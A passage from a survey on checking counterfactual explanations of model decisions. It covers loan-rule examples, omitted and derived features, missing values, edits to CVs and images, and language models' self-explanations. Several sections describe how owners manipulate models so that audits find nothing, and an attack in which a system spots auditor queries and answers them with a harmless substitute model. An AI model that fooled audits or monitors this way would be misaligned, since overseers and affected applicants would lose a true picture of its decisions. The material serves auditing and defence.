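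Under the guarantor rule, the three changes can be made in six orders. The income change is the one that changes the decision in four of them, the debt change in one and the guarantor in one, so the weights are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Suppose the lender instead approved anyone with an income of at least 50, and also anyone with a debt of at most 10 and a guarantor. A higher income would then have been enough by itself, but the weights would be the same. An applicant who sees only the weights therefore can't tell whether a raise alone would have secured the loan.

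Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same thing in the Lending Club data. For another refused applicant, they let only the loan amount and the income change. Either change alone would have reversed the refusal, and SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5. When they made the lender stricter by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but SHAP still gave each a weight of 0.5.

Because the weights are averages, a feature's positive and negative effects can also cancel out. In one of the paper's constructed examples, a feature helps in two of the six orders, hurts in two and has no effect in the other two. Its weight is zero, yet changing it alone reverses the decision. When the weights describe the score, as they usually do, a feature can have a large weight without affecting the decision. In another example, the score is 22 and the threshold is 1. The feature with the largest weight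 contributes 10 points, but it adds points only after one of the other two features has already raised the score to the threshold, so it never affects the decision.

The researchers acknowledge that this is a poor reason to abandon SHAP, which its designers built to describe predictions. SHAP also has the advantage of giving a single list of weights, while one refused applicant in the Lending Club data had 15 irreducible sets. But "if X had been different, you would have got the loan" is a claim about which changes are enough, and the weights don't show that.

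### Stating what has to stay the same

Even an irreducible set of changes doesn't show whether the features left out of it matter. The explanation under the guarantor rule leaves out the guarantor, and an income of 52 and a debt of 8 bring approval with or without one. The explanation under the points rule leaves out income, but a debt of 8 brings approval only if the applicant's income doesn't fall too far.

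Beckers turns the remedy from the first section into a formal definition. A counterfactual explanation lists the changed features with their old and new values, the features that must stay at their actual values, and the features left to adjust. All other features may take any value. Whatever those values are, the old values of the changed features must lead to the old decision, and the new values must lead to the new decision. In a good explanation, none of the three lists could be shorter.

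In the example of the loan rule from the first section, Beckers treats the $2,500 of the balance that didn't come from salary as an initial deposit. Beckers also adds a safe-deposit box, which the bank's richest customers rent but which doesn't affect the decision.

| Change in salary | Must stay at its actual value | Must be left to adjust | May take any value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75,000 to $100,000 | Balance | Nothing | Initial deposit, safe-deposit box |
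| $75,000 to $85,000 | Initial deposit | Balance | Safe-deposit box |

Someone who reads the whole second row won't mistakenly spend the savings. When someone sets all of a model's inputs directly, nothing is left to adjust, and they only need to work out which features must stay the same and which can change.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, have automated this separation. Their program first looks for an irreducible set of features that could reverse the decision. It starts with all the features and drops them one by one, each time asking a solver whether some new values for the remaining ones would still work. This yields a file with the new decision. The program then goes through the unchanged features, frees each in turn, and asks whether the new decision would survive every value that the freed features could take. If not, the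 feature goes on the list of those that must stay the same. For the points rule, with a new debt of 8, income goes on the list. (Any income from 36 upwards would do, but the method only distinguishes between keeping the actual value and allowing all values.)

The researchers tried this on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets. For collections of decision trees, the median explanation changed one feature and held seven in place, and on average 58% of the features were free. For small neural networks, the median explanation also changed one feature but held 16 in place, and on average only 22% of the features were free. In about 12% of these cases no features were free, so the guarantee covered a single file.

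The same study provides the best evidence that the changes a search returns need testing. Ignatiev and colleagues took the answers that other methods had produced and computed, for each, a minimal set of feature values that guaranteed the new decision. Undoing a change to a feature outside that set can't reverse the new decision. On the tree models, an implementation of the method by Wachter and colleagues changed about 21 features on average, while minimal sets for the same predictions had about two. In 99.2% of its successful answers at least one changed feature was unnecessary, and in those answers one could have undone about half of the changes at once. That method minimises the total distance rather than the number of changed features, so it was bound to do badly on this test. But DiCE, which usually changed only two or three features, also changed an unnecessary one in 22.6% of its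 answers.

### Necessary and sufficient reasons

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* also distinguishes between changes that are enough for one person and changes that are enough whatever else is true. It sorts counterfactual explanations into two forms. A *sufficient reason* gives new values whose presence would have changed the decision, while a *necessary reason* gives values in the original file whose absence would have changed it.

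A sufficient reason for an individual decision can be weak or strong, which the paper calls credulous or sceptical. A credulous reason is sufficient given the rest of this person's file. A debt of 8 is a credulous reason under the points rule, because someone else with that debt and an income of 30 would score only 14. A sceptical reason is sufficient whatever the rest of the file contains, as an income of 52 with a debt of 8 is under the guarantor rule. The paper finds that nearly all existing methods produce credulous reasons, so advice given to one applicant may not work for another.

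The paper proves that no method can always offer a sceptical reason if the reason may contain only new values. Suppose a model approves a file when exactly one of two boxes is ticked. If neither box is ticked, ticking the first brings approval, but only while the second stays empty. The guarantee therefore has to mention the second box, even though it doesn't change. The list of held features in Ignatiev and colleagues' method serves this purpose.

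For an individual decision, the paper counts feature values as necessary reasons only if *any* other values of those features would have changed the outcome. An income of 45 and a debt of 20 fail this test under the guarantor rule, because an income of 46 and a debt of 19 would still have meant refusal. The bands "income below 50 and debt above 10" pass, because leaving both always brings approval. The paper argues that necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people better because they are short and cover many possible changes. For numerical features, someone has to choose suitable bands first.

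The remaining two of the paper's five types concern a whole class of decisions. In the paper's example, a model that recommends outings picks the beach on hot days and only then, so heat is a necessary reason for every beach recommendation. The guarantor rule has no single reason that is necessary for all its refusals, because it refuses some people for low income and others for debt without a guarantor.

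Other researchers use these terms differently. Ignatiev and colleagues note that some call a set of features a "sufficient reason" when it guarantees the *present* decision. An income of 45 would then be a sufficient reason for refusal under the guarantor rule, whereas a sufficient reason in the sense used above would bring approval.

### What the tests cost

Every additional change doubles the number of subsets. Three changes give 8 versions of the file, 20 give about a million and 40 give more than a trillion. A model that scores 100,000 files a second would need about ten seconds to score the million versions and about four months to score the trillion. There is no good reason to skip the full test when an explanation names only a handful of features.

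For longer lists of changes, Fernández-Loría and colleagues start with an empty set and add changes, trying first those that move the score most. When a combination reverses the decision, they check all of its subsets, keep the smallest that also reverses it, and continue searching for other explanations. The search is fast if small sets are enough to reverse the decision, but it stops after a fixed number of rounds and can miss some explanations.

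Dropping changes one by one takes even fewer tests, only 20 for 20 changes, but it can go wrong when the new values are fixed. A change may seem necessary early on only because it offsets a harmful change that the tester drops later. Ignatiev and colleagues avoid this by allowing the features still in the set to take any values. If a set of features can change the outcome, any larger set containing it can too, so a single pass is enough. However, each test then requires a solver instead of one run of the model.

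For the tree models, the whole procedure took a median of half a second. Listing *all* the counterfactuals with the fewest changes was much harder, and 428 of the 3,755 attempts reached a five-minute limit. The neural networks had at most 1,121 trainable parameters, so the times are weak evidence of how long large networks would take.

Theory suggests that this testing will be difficult for larger models. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* analyses models that can be written as a logical formula over yes/no features. For these models, it is easy to check that a stated change reverses one person's decision, but checking that it does so whatever the other features are is co-NP-complete, which makes it similar in difficulty to finding the smallest change. Baron's complete list of causes would require testing every group of features at every possible value, and Baron leaves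 open whether this is feasible in practice.

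## Finding changes that the explanation does not mention

The tests in the previous section start from a list of changed features. The explanation given to an applicant may leave out some of them, and the counterfactual case it describes may differ from the real one in ways the list does not include.

### What it means to leave a feature out

Wachter and colleagues describe the results of their search in sentences whose wording "only describes the alterations to the original data". For the second law student, this gives "If your LSAT was 32.4, you would have an average predicted score (0)". Grades and race don't appear because neither changed. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) also represents an altered case by "listing only the set of features where it differs" from the original.

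Under this convention, a feature that the sentence doesn't name has kept its original value. This keeps the sentence short, since most models take many inputs. It doesn't mean that the unnamed features are unimportant, or that the applicant is free to change them. But if a writer leaves out a feature that did change, the sentence describes a different file from the one the search found, possibly one that nobody has run through the model.

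### The rebuild-and-rerun check

The basic check is to rebuild the file from the sentence alone. The tester takes the original file, enters the values exactly as printed in the sentence, leaves everything else unchanged, and runs the same version of the model. If the decision doesn't change, the sentence is false. The tester should take the values from the sentence, not from the search output, because the check is meant to catch whatever was lost between the two. If the check fails, comparing the rebuilt file with the search's file column by column shows what the writer left out.

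The network predicted a first-year grade of 0.54 for the second law student, and the search's target was the average, 0. With scaled squared differences, the search lowered the student's LSAT score from 48 to 33.1 and earlier grades from 3.7 to 3.5. A writer might think the 0.2-point drop in grades is too small to mention beside the 15-point drop in LSAT score, and write "If your LSAT was 33.1, you would have an average predicted score."

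The rebuilt file has grades of 3.7 and an LSAT score of 33.1. The study gives no prediction for that file, but the search with absolute differences left the grades at 3.7 and had to lower the LSAT score to 32.4 to bring the prediction down to the average of 0. At 33.1 the prediction is therefore still above average, so the sentence is false, though not by much. The missing 0.7 points are a small part of the 15.6-point drop, and if the prediction falls at a steady rate, it would be about 0.02 instead of 0.

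A gap this small could come from one search stopping slightly early. But in three of the other four students' results, leaving out the small change in grades also makes the LSAT figure fall short, by between 0.1 and 0.8 points. (For the first student, the two searches give the same LSAT score to one decimal place.)

An earlier version of the same search could lead to a more serious omission. Before Wachter and colleagues restricted race to 0 or 1, the search with scaled squared differences returned grades of 3.5, an LSAT score of 39.5 and a race of 0.4. Because a race of 0.4 is meaningless, a writer might leave it out along with the grades and report only the LSAT score. Lowering the LSAT score to 39.5 alone is little more than half of the necessary drop, and would leave the prediction at about 0.25. Readers also wouldn't learn that the search reached its target partly by changing race.

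### Small changes dropped for brevity

In both of these sentences, the writer leaves out a change to keep the explanation short or readable. The same can happen under the loan rule. With squared differences, the search adds $4,808 to the balance and $962 to the salary. "If your balance had been $29,808, you would have got the loan" leaves out the raise, and without it the total is $224,040, which is $960 too low. The writer could mention the raise, but it is simpler to increase the balance to $30,000 and leave the salary unchanged.

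When a search has made many small changes, the tester needs to undo all the unnamed ones together. Suppose the altered file scores three points above the threshold and four of the small changes contributed a point each. Undoing any one of them leaves the approval in place, so each looks safe to omit from the explanation, but undoing all four takes the score below the threshold.

Small omissions matter because a search for the smallest change tends to stop just past the threshold. In *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, Virgolin (2022) studied small unfavorable shifts in a person's circumstances, separating shifts in the features an explanation names from shifts in those it leaves alone. These shifts could make the required change much harder than expected, or even impossible. Shifts in the named features were easier to guard against than shifts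 in the others.

### Features computed from other features

Some of a model's inputs are calculated from others. Suppose a lender's model takes an applicant's income, debt and debt-to-income ratio, and refuses anyone whose ratio is above 35%. An applicant with $50,000 of income and $20,000 of debt has a ratio of 40%. "If your debt had been $17,500, you would have got the loan" is true, because the ratio would then have been 35%. But a tester who changes only the debt column leaves the ratio at 40%, gets a refusal and wrongly concludes that the sentence is false.

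The opposite mistake is harder to notice. A search that treats the three columns as independent may lower the ratio to 35% and leave income and debt unchanged. The model approves this file, so the sentence "If your debt-to-income ratio had been 35%, you would have got the loan" passes the check, even though someone who owes $20,000 and earns $50,000 must have a ratio of 40%. The applicant could reach 35% by paying off $2,500 or by earning about $57,100. If the model also uses income and debt directly, it might approve the applicant after one of these changes but not the other.

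A tester can avoid both mistakes by entering the new values on the original application form and letting the software recalculate the rest. A tester who has only the search's file can instead recompute each derived column from its sources and check whether the numbers agree. The Lending Club explanation in the previous section, which combined a small loan with a large instalment, would fail this test.

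*Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* builds such links into the search. Its method, DANCE, learns linear and nonlinear relationships between features from the data and uses them as constraints, so that the search can't change one feature without adjusting those linked to it. This is useful when nobody has written the relationship down, but unnecessary for a ratio, whose formula is already known.

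Recalculation should cover only what follows by definition. On the ceteris paribus reading, savings that might grow with income stay as they were.

### Missing values

Application forms often have blank fields, and many systems fill them with a default, such as the average for other applicants. The completed file then differs from the person's real situation before the search for a counterfactual begins.

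Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, illustrate the problem with a model that outputs yes when two numbers add up to at least 4. Someone's true values are 1 and 1, but the first is missing from the file and the software fills in a 2. The file now contains 2 and 1, so raising the second number to 2 brings the total to 4. But the person's true values would then be 1 and 2, which add up to only 3.

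One study tested ten search methods on four datasets with 4 to 11 features. The researchers deleted one, two or three values at random from each case, filled the gaps in three ways, and ran the searches. Then they applied the proposed changes to the true data. With one value missing, the changes gave the desired result in a median of 71% of cases across experiments with ordinary methods, and 86% with methods designed to withstand small changes to the model or the data. With three missing, the medians were 59% and 70%. Filling a gap with values from similar cases worked better than using the average.

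The rebuild-and-rerun check would have missed nearly all of these failures, because nine of the ten methods always produced the desired result on the filled-in files. The tenth, the search by Wachter and colleagues, succeeded in 84.6% of cases. When a file contains defaults, the tester should therefore repeat the check with other plausible values in the gaps. ARMIN, one of the ten methods, similarly looks for a change that works under several different fill-ins. It did about as well as the best of the others, but its altered files were the least realistic.

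Deleting values at random may also understate the problem, because people often have a reason for leaving a box empty. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026), in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a loan applicant who first gives only basic information, because of privacy concerns or a lack of time, and adds more after being refused. Such an applicant may replace a default with a true figure without realising that this changes the file. Leofante and colleagues argue that a counterfactual makes little sense if a lender's rule can't assess an incomplete application. A lender that fills the gaps with defaults can give a counterfactual, but it should state the defaults: "You did not tell us how long you have lived at your address, so we assumed six years. On that assumption, an income of $52,000 would have been enough."

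### Confidential features

A lender may refuse to disclose some of the information its model uses. Barocas and colleagues see a general tension between making explanations useful and keeping the model secret. A *hidden feature* is one that affects the outcome but that the recipient of the explanation doesn't see, such as an internal fraud rating.

Suppose a lender calculates a score as income minus twice the debt minus a confidential fraud rating, and requires at least 20 points. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and a rating of 6 scores 14. The search for a counterfactual returns an income of 43 and a rating of 3, which scores exactly 20. If the lender's letter tells the applicant only that an income of 43 would have been enough, it is false, because that income with the old rating scores 17. Someone at the lender can discover this by recomputing the score with only the income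 changed, then repeat the search with the rating fixed at 6, which returns an income of 46. The lender can then give a true explanation without disclosing the rating.

The applicant can't do the same, because the rating isn't on any form they have seen. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares such an applicant to someone a nightclub bouncer turns away because of their skin colour. The bouncer gives a different reason, and the person can confirm that this reason applies to them and that they were refused entry, but not that the reason caused the refusal.

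Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a single explanation from a remote system can never rule out that the decision used a forbidden feature. A dishonest provider can make the decision with its real model, then build and explain a second model that ignores the forbidden features but gives the same answer for this person. Such a model always exists, because it has to agree with the real one on only a single case. Comparing several cases can expose the deception, since two people who differ only in a forbidden feature may get different decisions. But when Le Merrer and Trédan simulated a search for such inconsistencies in German credit data, the chance of finding one was low.

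Their proof concerns explanations of the form "this reason led to this decision". A counterfactual explanation also predicts the decision on a second file. An applicant who can submit that file, with nothing else changed, can catch a false prediction, but the test can't reveal a hidden feature that kept the same value in both files.

### Facts outside the data

The model may have no column at all for something that matters to the final decision. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, consider an applicant who earns €50,000 and hears that €100,000 would have been enough. They then add conditions:

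- With an income of €100,000, the applicant would have got the loan.
- With an income of €100,000 or more and a conviction for serious financial fraud, the applicant would not have got it.
- With the same income and a conviction that a court later overturned, followed by a medal, the applicant would have got it after all.

All three statements can be true together, as in Goodman's match example. The first is about the closest situation in which the applicant earns €100,000, where an applicant with a clean record would still have a clean record. If the applicant has a conviction, that situation includes it, and the first statement is false because the applicant would not have got the loan even with the higher income.

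If convictions aren't in the data, rerunning the model can't reveal that a conviction would block the loan. The model would approve the altered application anyway, and a background check or a member of staff would lead to a refusal later. To find such obstacles, the tester has to follow the application through the lender's whole process and list every other point at which it can fail, such as identity checks, legal restrictions and manual review. The tester then needs to find out whether this applicant passed each one. If nobody checked because the model had already refused the application, the lender may only be able to say honestly that "the model would have approved you".

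Asher and colleagues also propose a way to measure how vulnerable a short explanation is to added conditions. They count how often the decision flips as one makes further changes. For some models it flips once and then stays the same, so no additional change can undo the result. If the decision keeps flipping, a short explanation is risky, because the next unmentioned change may reverse the decision. But the measure covers only the features in the model's data. They acknowledge that their analysis assumes these features include everything relevant, and that this assumption is false for typical systems.

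A true explanation can also conceal something. In another version of the example, the applicant would have got the loan on an income of €50,000 if she had been a man. The lender can choose to give the true explanation about income and leave out the one about sex.

### Deliberate concealment

Most of the omissions described so far could be accidents. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model's owner can deliberately train the model so that a tiny, unmentioned change to the input leads to a completely different explanation.

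In one hypothetical case, a model's owner wants to favour one group, and an auditor checks whether explanations require equally large changes from everyone. When the auditor runs a standard search, the two groups appear to need similar changes. But if the owner first shifts the favoured group's data slightly, the same search finds much smaller changes that lead to approval. In one example, the shift was half a year in a man's age.

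The trick works because step-by-step searches tend to get stuck at poor solutions. The owner trains the model in two stages. In the first, the owner finds a small shift that takes people in the favoured group close to approval, while keeping the model accurate. In the second, the owner keeps that shift constant and adjusts the model so that searches from the real data end far away for both groups, while searches from the shifted data end nearby.

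Slack and colleagues tried this with neural networks on two datasets. In German Credit, the model predicts credit risk, and women were the disadvantaged group. In Communities and Crime, the model predicts whether an American community has violent crime, and majority-black communities were the disadvantaged group. The table gives the average size of the necessary change in Communities and Crime for four search methods.

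| Search method | Majority-black communities | Other communities | Other communities after the shift | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1 times |
| Sparse Wachter | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3 times |
| Prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6 times |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5 times |

An auditor who saw only the first two columns of figures would find little to object to, except perhaps with DiCE. In German Credit the reductions were smaller, between 1.8 and 2.2 times, probably because the search could use only 7 features instead of 99. Some of the German Credit figures don't agree with one another. For the prototype method, the paper lists costs of 10.51 and 13.98 but a difference of 0.06. The manipulated models were at most 3.3 percentage points less accurate than normal ones. The easier changes also led to more realistic files than the original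 changes did, so a check for realism would not have raised suspicion.

The rebuild-and-rerun check catches this only if the letter leaves out the shift and the approval depends on it. Otherwise, each letter is true. The deception lies in the comparison between the groups, which the auditor bases on searches that missed the easier changes. An exact solver would not get stuck in this way, and Slack and colleagues call for explanations that come with a guarantee of optimality. They also tested three cheaper defences on Communities and Crime:

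- Starting the search from a randomly disturbed copy of the file cut the advantage for the Wachter method to 1.2 times, though the model was then only 75.3% accurate.
- Removing features from the search, from 99 down to 59, left the owner unable to produce the easy explanations, with little effect on accuracy.
- Using a network with a quarter of the parameters weakened the manipulation substantially, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

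The attack assumes that the owner knows which search the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues consider this realistic because regulators often publish their tests, but they did not examine whether the manipulation still works when the owner guesses wrong. They also did not try it on decision trees.

Later work suggests that cherry-picked explanations are hard to detect. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, simulated a provider that claimed to report the explanation with the fewest changes, but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the full code and the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, and found eight explanations in the first hundred that were worse than the stated rule allowed.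 Without the seeds, an auditor could not use the usual measures of quality to tell the restricted search from an unrestricted one, because the restricted search needed fewer changes on average in 25 of 100 paired comparisons.

Hinns and colleagues conclude that rerunning a provider's procedure can confirm that it produces the reported explanation, but can't show what else the provider tried and left out. They prefer to limit the provider's freedom in advance through seeds fixed by policy, full disclosure of settings and computing budgets, and common standards for each industry.

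An outsider also has to be sure that the model being tested is the one that makes the real decisions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an attack on SHAP and on LIME, which explains a decision by fitting a simple model to similar cases. The system detects an auditor's artificial queries and answers them with a harmless substitute model. *ExpProof* (2025) offers a cryptographic defence that keeps the model's weights secret. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which prevents it from swapping them later, and attaches to each decision a proof that the committed model produced both the decision and the explanation. So far the method covers LIME but not counterfactual explanations, and it treats the person's data as public, so it doesn't solve the problem of confidential features.

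### When an omission is harmless

Omitting a change doesn't make the explanation false if the decision still flips when the tester changes only the named features. Under the points rule in the previous section, for example, leaving out the lower income makes the explanation better. The explanation also doesn't need to mention a ratio that follows from a debt it already gives, provided that the tester recalculated the ratio.

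Deciding which facts outside the data to mention takes more judgement, because no letter could list every condition for a loan. The letter should state the conditions that the lender will check and that could plausibly count against this applicant. A lender that has already confirmed the applicant's clean record can leave out fraud. If it checks records only after the model approves someone, it should add "subject to a background check".

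Whether an omission is harmless also depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose a search changes an applicant's race and income, and the rerun shows that the income change alone would have been enough. A letter that mentions only income is accurate and gives the applicant the amount they would have needed. Someone investigating discrimination would still want to know that the search changed race, since it may have done so because race affects the score. The lender should therefore keep a complete record of the search, even when leaving some changes out of the letter is harmless to the applicant.

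## Texts, images and language models, where features cannot be set one at a time

In a table, someone can change a salary and leave every other cell alone. A CV has no single cell for gender, which a person or model infers from a first name, pronouns, membership of a women's football team and perhaps the way the applicant describes their work. To turn a man's CV into a woman's, an editor has to rewrite several passages, and the new version may also be longer, sound warmer or suggest less experience. If a screening model's decision then changes, any of these differences could be the reason.

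The summary "if you had been a woman" names one attribute (a property such as gender or tone that many words carry together), but the two texts may differ in several. The rebuild-and-rerun check can't detect this because it only confirms, correctly, that the model decides differently about the new text.

### Keeping the edit narrow

The obvious remedy is to change as few words as possible, but even small edits can change more than the intended feature. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) edits résumés by changing "Brad" to "Brenda", swapping the pronouns after the name, or putting "male" or "female" before a job title. Few people call themselves a "male Director of Information Technology", so a model might react to the odd phrase rather than the gender.

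*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) changes gender in application documents almost as if it were a column in a table. A language model marks signs of gender in an applicant's essays, references and résumé, and stores male, female and neutral wordings for each. A different model checks the replacements. A file-comparison program then confirms that restoring the original wordings reproduces the original document. This check shows that the text outside the marked passages is unchanged, but it can't show that the first model marked every sign of gender.

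Free rewriting needs closer supervision. For *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026), a person reviewed every gender-swapped profile, mainly for altered technical terms, changes to the gender of someone other than the applicant, and stray formatting changes. These errors were fairly rare. Ethnic origin is harder to swap because it can show in a foreign university or a career path, and replacing the university also changes the applicant's qualifications.

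Even if an edit changes nothing in the CV except the signs of gender, it shows only how the screening model responds to those signs in this document. It doesn't show how the model would respond to the CV the applicant would have written after living as a woman. *LIBERTy* (2026) points out that people and language models both edit by making small changes that seem to fit, and these may not match the process that produced the text.

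### Checking what else changed

An editor can start by measuring the attributes that were supposed to stay the same. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) compared German résumés that language models had written for men and for women. It counted total words, words that suggest ambition or assertiveness, and words that suggest warmth or cooperation, and found no systematic differences. An editor can compare the two versions of an edited CV with the same counts, but this won't reveal differences in anything the editor didn't count.

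A control edit can catch the remaining side effects of editing. The editor makes a second version in the same way but leaves the named attribute alone. If the decision changes for that version too, the change should not be attributed to the named attribute. In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o's scores for IT résumés averaged 4.12 for the originals, 4.30 for the female versions and 4.26 for the male versions. Most of the increase came with either edit, so comparing only the originals and the female versions would overstate any preference for women. In eight of the ten careers, both edits moved scores in the same direction.

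Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, included a control in their audit of nine language models. They wrote 20 résumés and made 31 versions of each, which differed only in a final section of additional information. In 30 versions this section hinted at one of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds, and in the other it contained no such hint. The models then had to choose between a résumé with the section and the same résumé without it. They picked the one with the section 58.8% to 63.4% of the time when it hinted at a background, depending on the background, and 64.8% of the time when it didn't. The models therefore apparently chose the fuller résumé regardless of the hint. Without the control, the results would have suggested that they favoured candidates who mention their background. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons.

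It also helps to reverse the edit. If an editor changes only the gender and then changes it back, the original text should return, or at least the original score. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, used this idea to study reward models, which score the answers of language models during training. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite film reviews so that one attribute changed and nothing else did. In one test the attribute was whether the review began with a vowel, which should hardly affect the score. They also put typos into 30% of the words, but only in reviews that began with a vowel. One review scored as follows:

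| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten back | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The opening vowel does not affect the score, which stays at −5.6 when the vowel returns in the third row. The score rises by two points between the first two rows because GPT-4o also corrected the typos, without being asked, when it removed the vowel. The reward model gives lower scores to text with typos.

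Reber and colleagues therefore compare the second version with the third, since both have been through the rewriter. As they added typos to more of the words, the usual comparison of original and rewrite showed an increasingly large false penalty for vowels, while the penalty in their comparison stayed near zero. They prove that their method gives the correct average effect if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and the effect of those changes on the score adds to the effect of everything else.

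The CV example could easily break the first condition. Suppose the rewriter makes a CV warmer when it changes the applicant to a woman, and more assertive when it changes the applicant to a man. Reversing the edit then restores the original tone along with the original gender, so the test misses the problem. Measuring the tone would reveal it. The method also estimates an average over many texts, so it can't show that the explanation of a single decision is correct.

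### Edited pictures

Editing software usually regenerates the whole picture, so unintended changes can appear anywhere. In *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) traced one cause in diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture that fits a list of attributes. To edit a photograph, the model works backwards to the noise that would have produced it, changes one attribute on the list, and generates a new picture from the same noise.

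The requested change often comes out too faint, so programs strengthen it with a guidance weight ω. The program then favours each candidate picture *x* in proportion to

*p*(*x*) · *p*(attributes | *x*)^ω

The exponent applies to every attribute on the list, including the unchanged ones. Suppose the list includes smiling and the editor changes only the sex. One candidate picture counts as smiling with probability 0.9 and another, with a fainter smile, with probability 0.6. If the attributes contribute independently, the smiling attribute multiplies the odds of the first picture over the second by 1.5 when ω is 1, and by 1.5³, or about 3.4, when ω is 3. The edited person may therefore smile more broadly than the original did, and a classifier that responds to smiles may change its answer because of the broader smile.

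Xia and colleagues give each group of attributes its own weight, so sex can have a weight of 3 while smiling keeps a weight of 1. In their experiments on photographs and medical images, separate weights reduced unintended changes, and reversing an edit restored the original image more closely. The user must know beforehand which attributes the edit should affect.

Other studies check the finished picture for unintended changes. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) scores each edited portrait for unrequested changes in race and gender, and flags any score of 3 or more. It scores skin tone separately, with 3 as the midpoint and higher scores for lightening. General measures of image quality don't reliably catch such changes, because a portrait can look good, match the instruction and still show a person of another race.

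Someone also has to decide which changes belong to the named attribute. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), reviewers checked pictures of faces after an editing program had changed the person's sex. Their guidelines listed ten attributes that could change, including makeup. Makeup isn't a sex characteristic, but the reviewers would otherwise have had to reject pictures for makeup alone. This is a reasonable way to keep enough pictures, but a classifier's answer could then change because of the makeup, in which case an explanation that mentions only sex would be incomplete.

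Holding too much fixed can also be a problem, because the changed feature may no longer fit the rest. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) changes the face but keeps the clothes, body and background, which can leave a man's face on a woman's body. This mismatch might itself affect the model's answer, so the study repeated its main analysis using only pictures in which face and body matched, and the gender effects remained.

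### When a language model explains its own answer

A language model can also write the counterfactual explanation itself. A doctor given a prediction of high heart-disease risk might ask the model what would have led to a low one, and be told that a blood pressure of 110 would have been enough. The model may never have tried that value, even though its answer sounds like the result of a search.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested such statements on problems small enough to check completely. In one, they gave a model a house's area and its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and asked whether the price was above $1.5 million. They asked each model about all 1,600 possible houses, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. The other two tasks were to predict income from age and education, and heart disease from four facts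 about a patient.

The researchers then asked each model to alter every case so that the model's own answer would change. In one version of the request they set no limit on the alteration, and in the other they asked for the smallest one that would work. The table gives the results for house prices. "Overshoot" is how much further the successful changes went than necessary, as a percentage of the greatest possible distance between two houses.

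| Model | Answer flipped, no limit | Overshoot, no limit | Answer flipped, smallest change | Overshoot, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 32% | 15% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 41% | 10% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 92% | 35% | 13% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 78% | 30% | 21% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 99.9% | 37% | 18% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 19% | 5% |
| o3 | 100% | 42% | 40% | 1% |

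With no limit on the size of the change, the models' explanations were nearly always true but gave little information. When o3 had to describe a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest one available in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. This flips the answer but doesn't show which feature mattered or how much of it was needed. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would flip the answer, most explanations were false because the change was too small. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest sufficient change 2.9% of the time with no limit and 14.9% of the time when asked for it.

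Mayne and colleagues found that in 30 samples of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer to the altered case, and instead reasoned as though another model would make the decision. Telling it to predict its own answer raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The failures did not arise because the models' answers were too unstable to predict. When the income question was reworded in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed explanations failed under every wording. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle either, since o3 always picked the closest of four houses in a separate test.

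A later experiment found better results for ordinary text. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) prompted ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and then to edit each review as little as possible so that their own answer would change. The smallest Llama model succeeded 3% of the time and the largest 82%. For the Qwen models, the figures were 17% and 94%. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the largest models succeeded 87% and 94% of the time. Success rates rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

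This seems to conflict with Mayne and colleagues' finding of no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. But all their open models had at least 27 billion parameters, and among the Qwen models the gains had almost stopped by 32 billion. Kalyvas and colleagues also set an easier task. A negative review becomes positive if enough of its critical words change, and they measured how much of the original text was kept, because nobody can list every possible review to find the smallest edit. In their illustration, a model turns a "dull, predictable" film that failed to engage its audience into one that is "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". To find out whether all three changes were necessary, one would have to test subsets of them.

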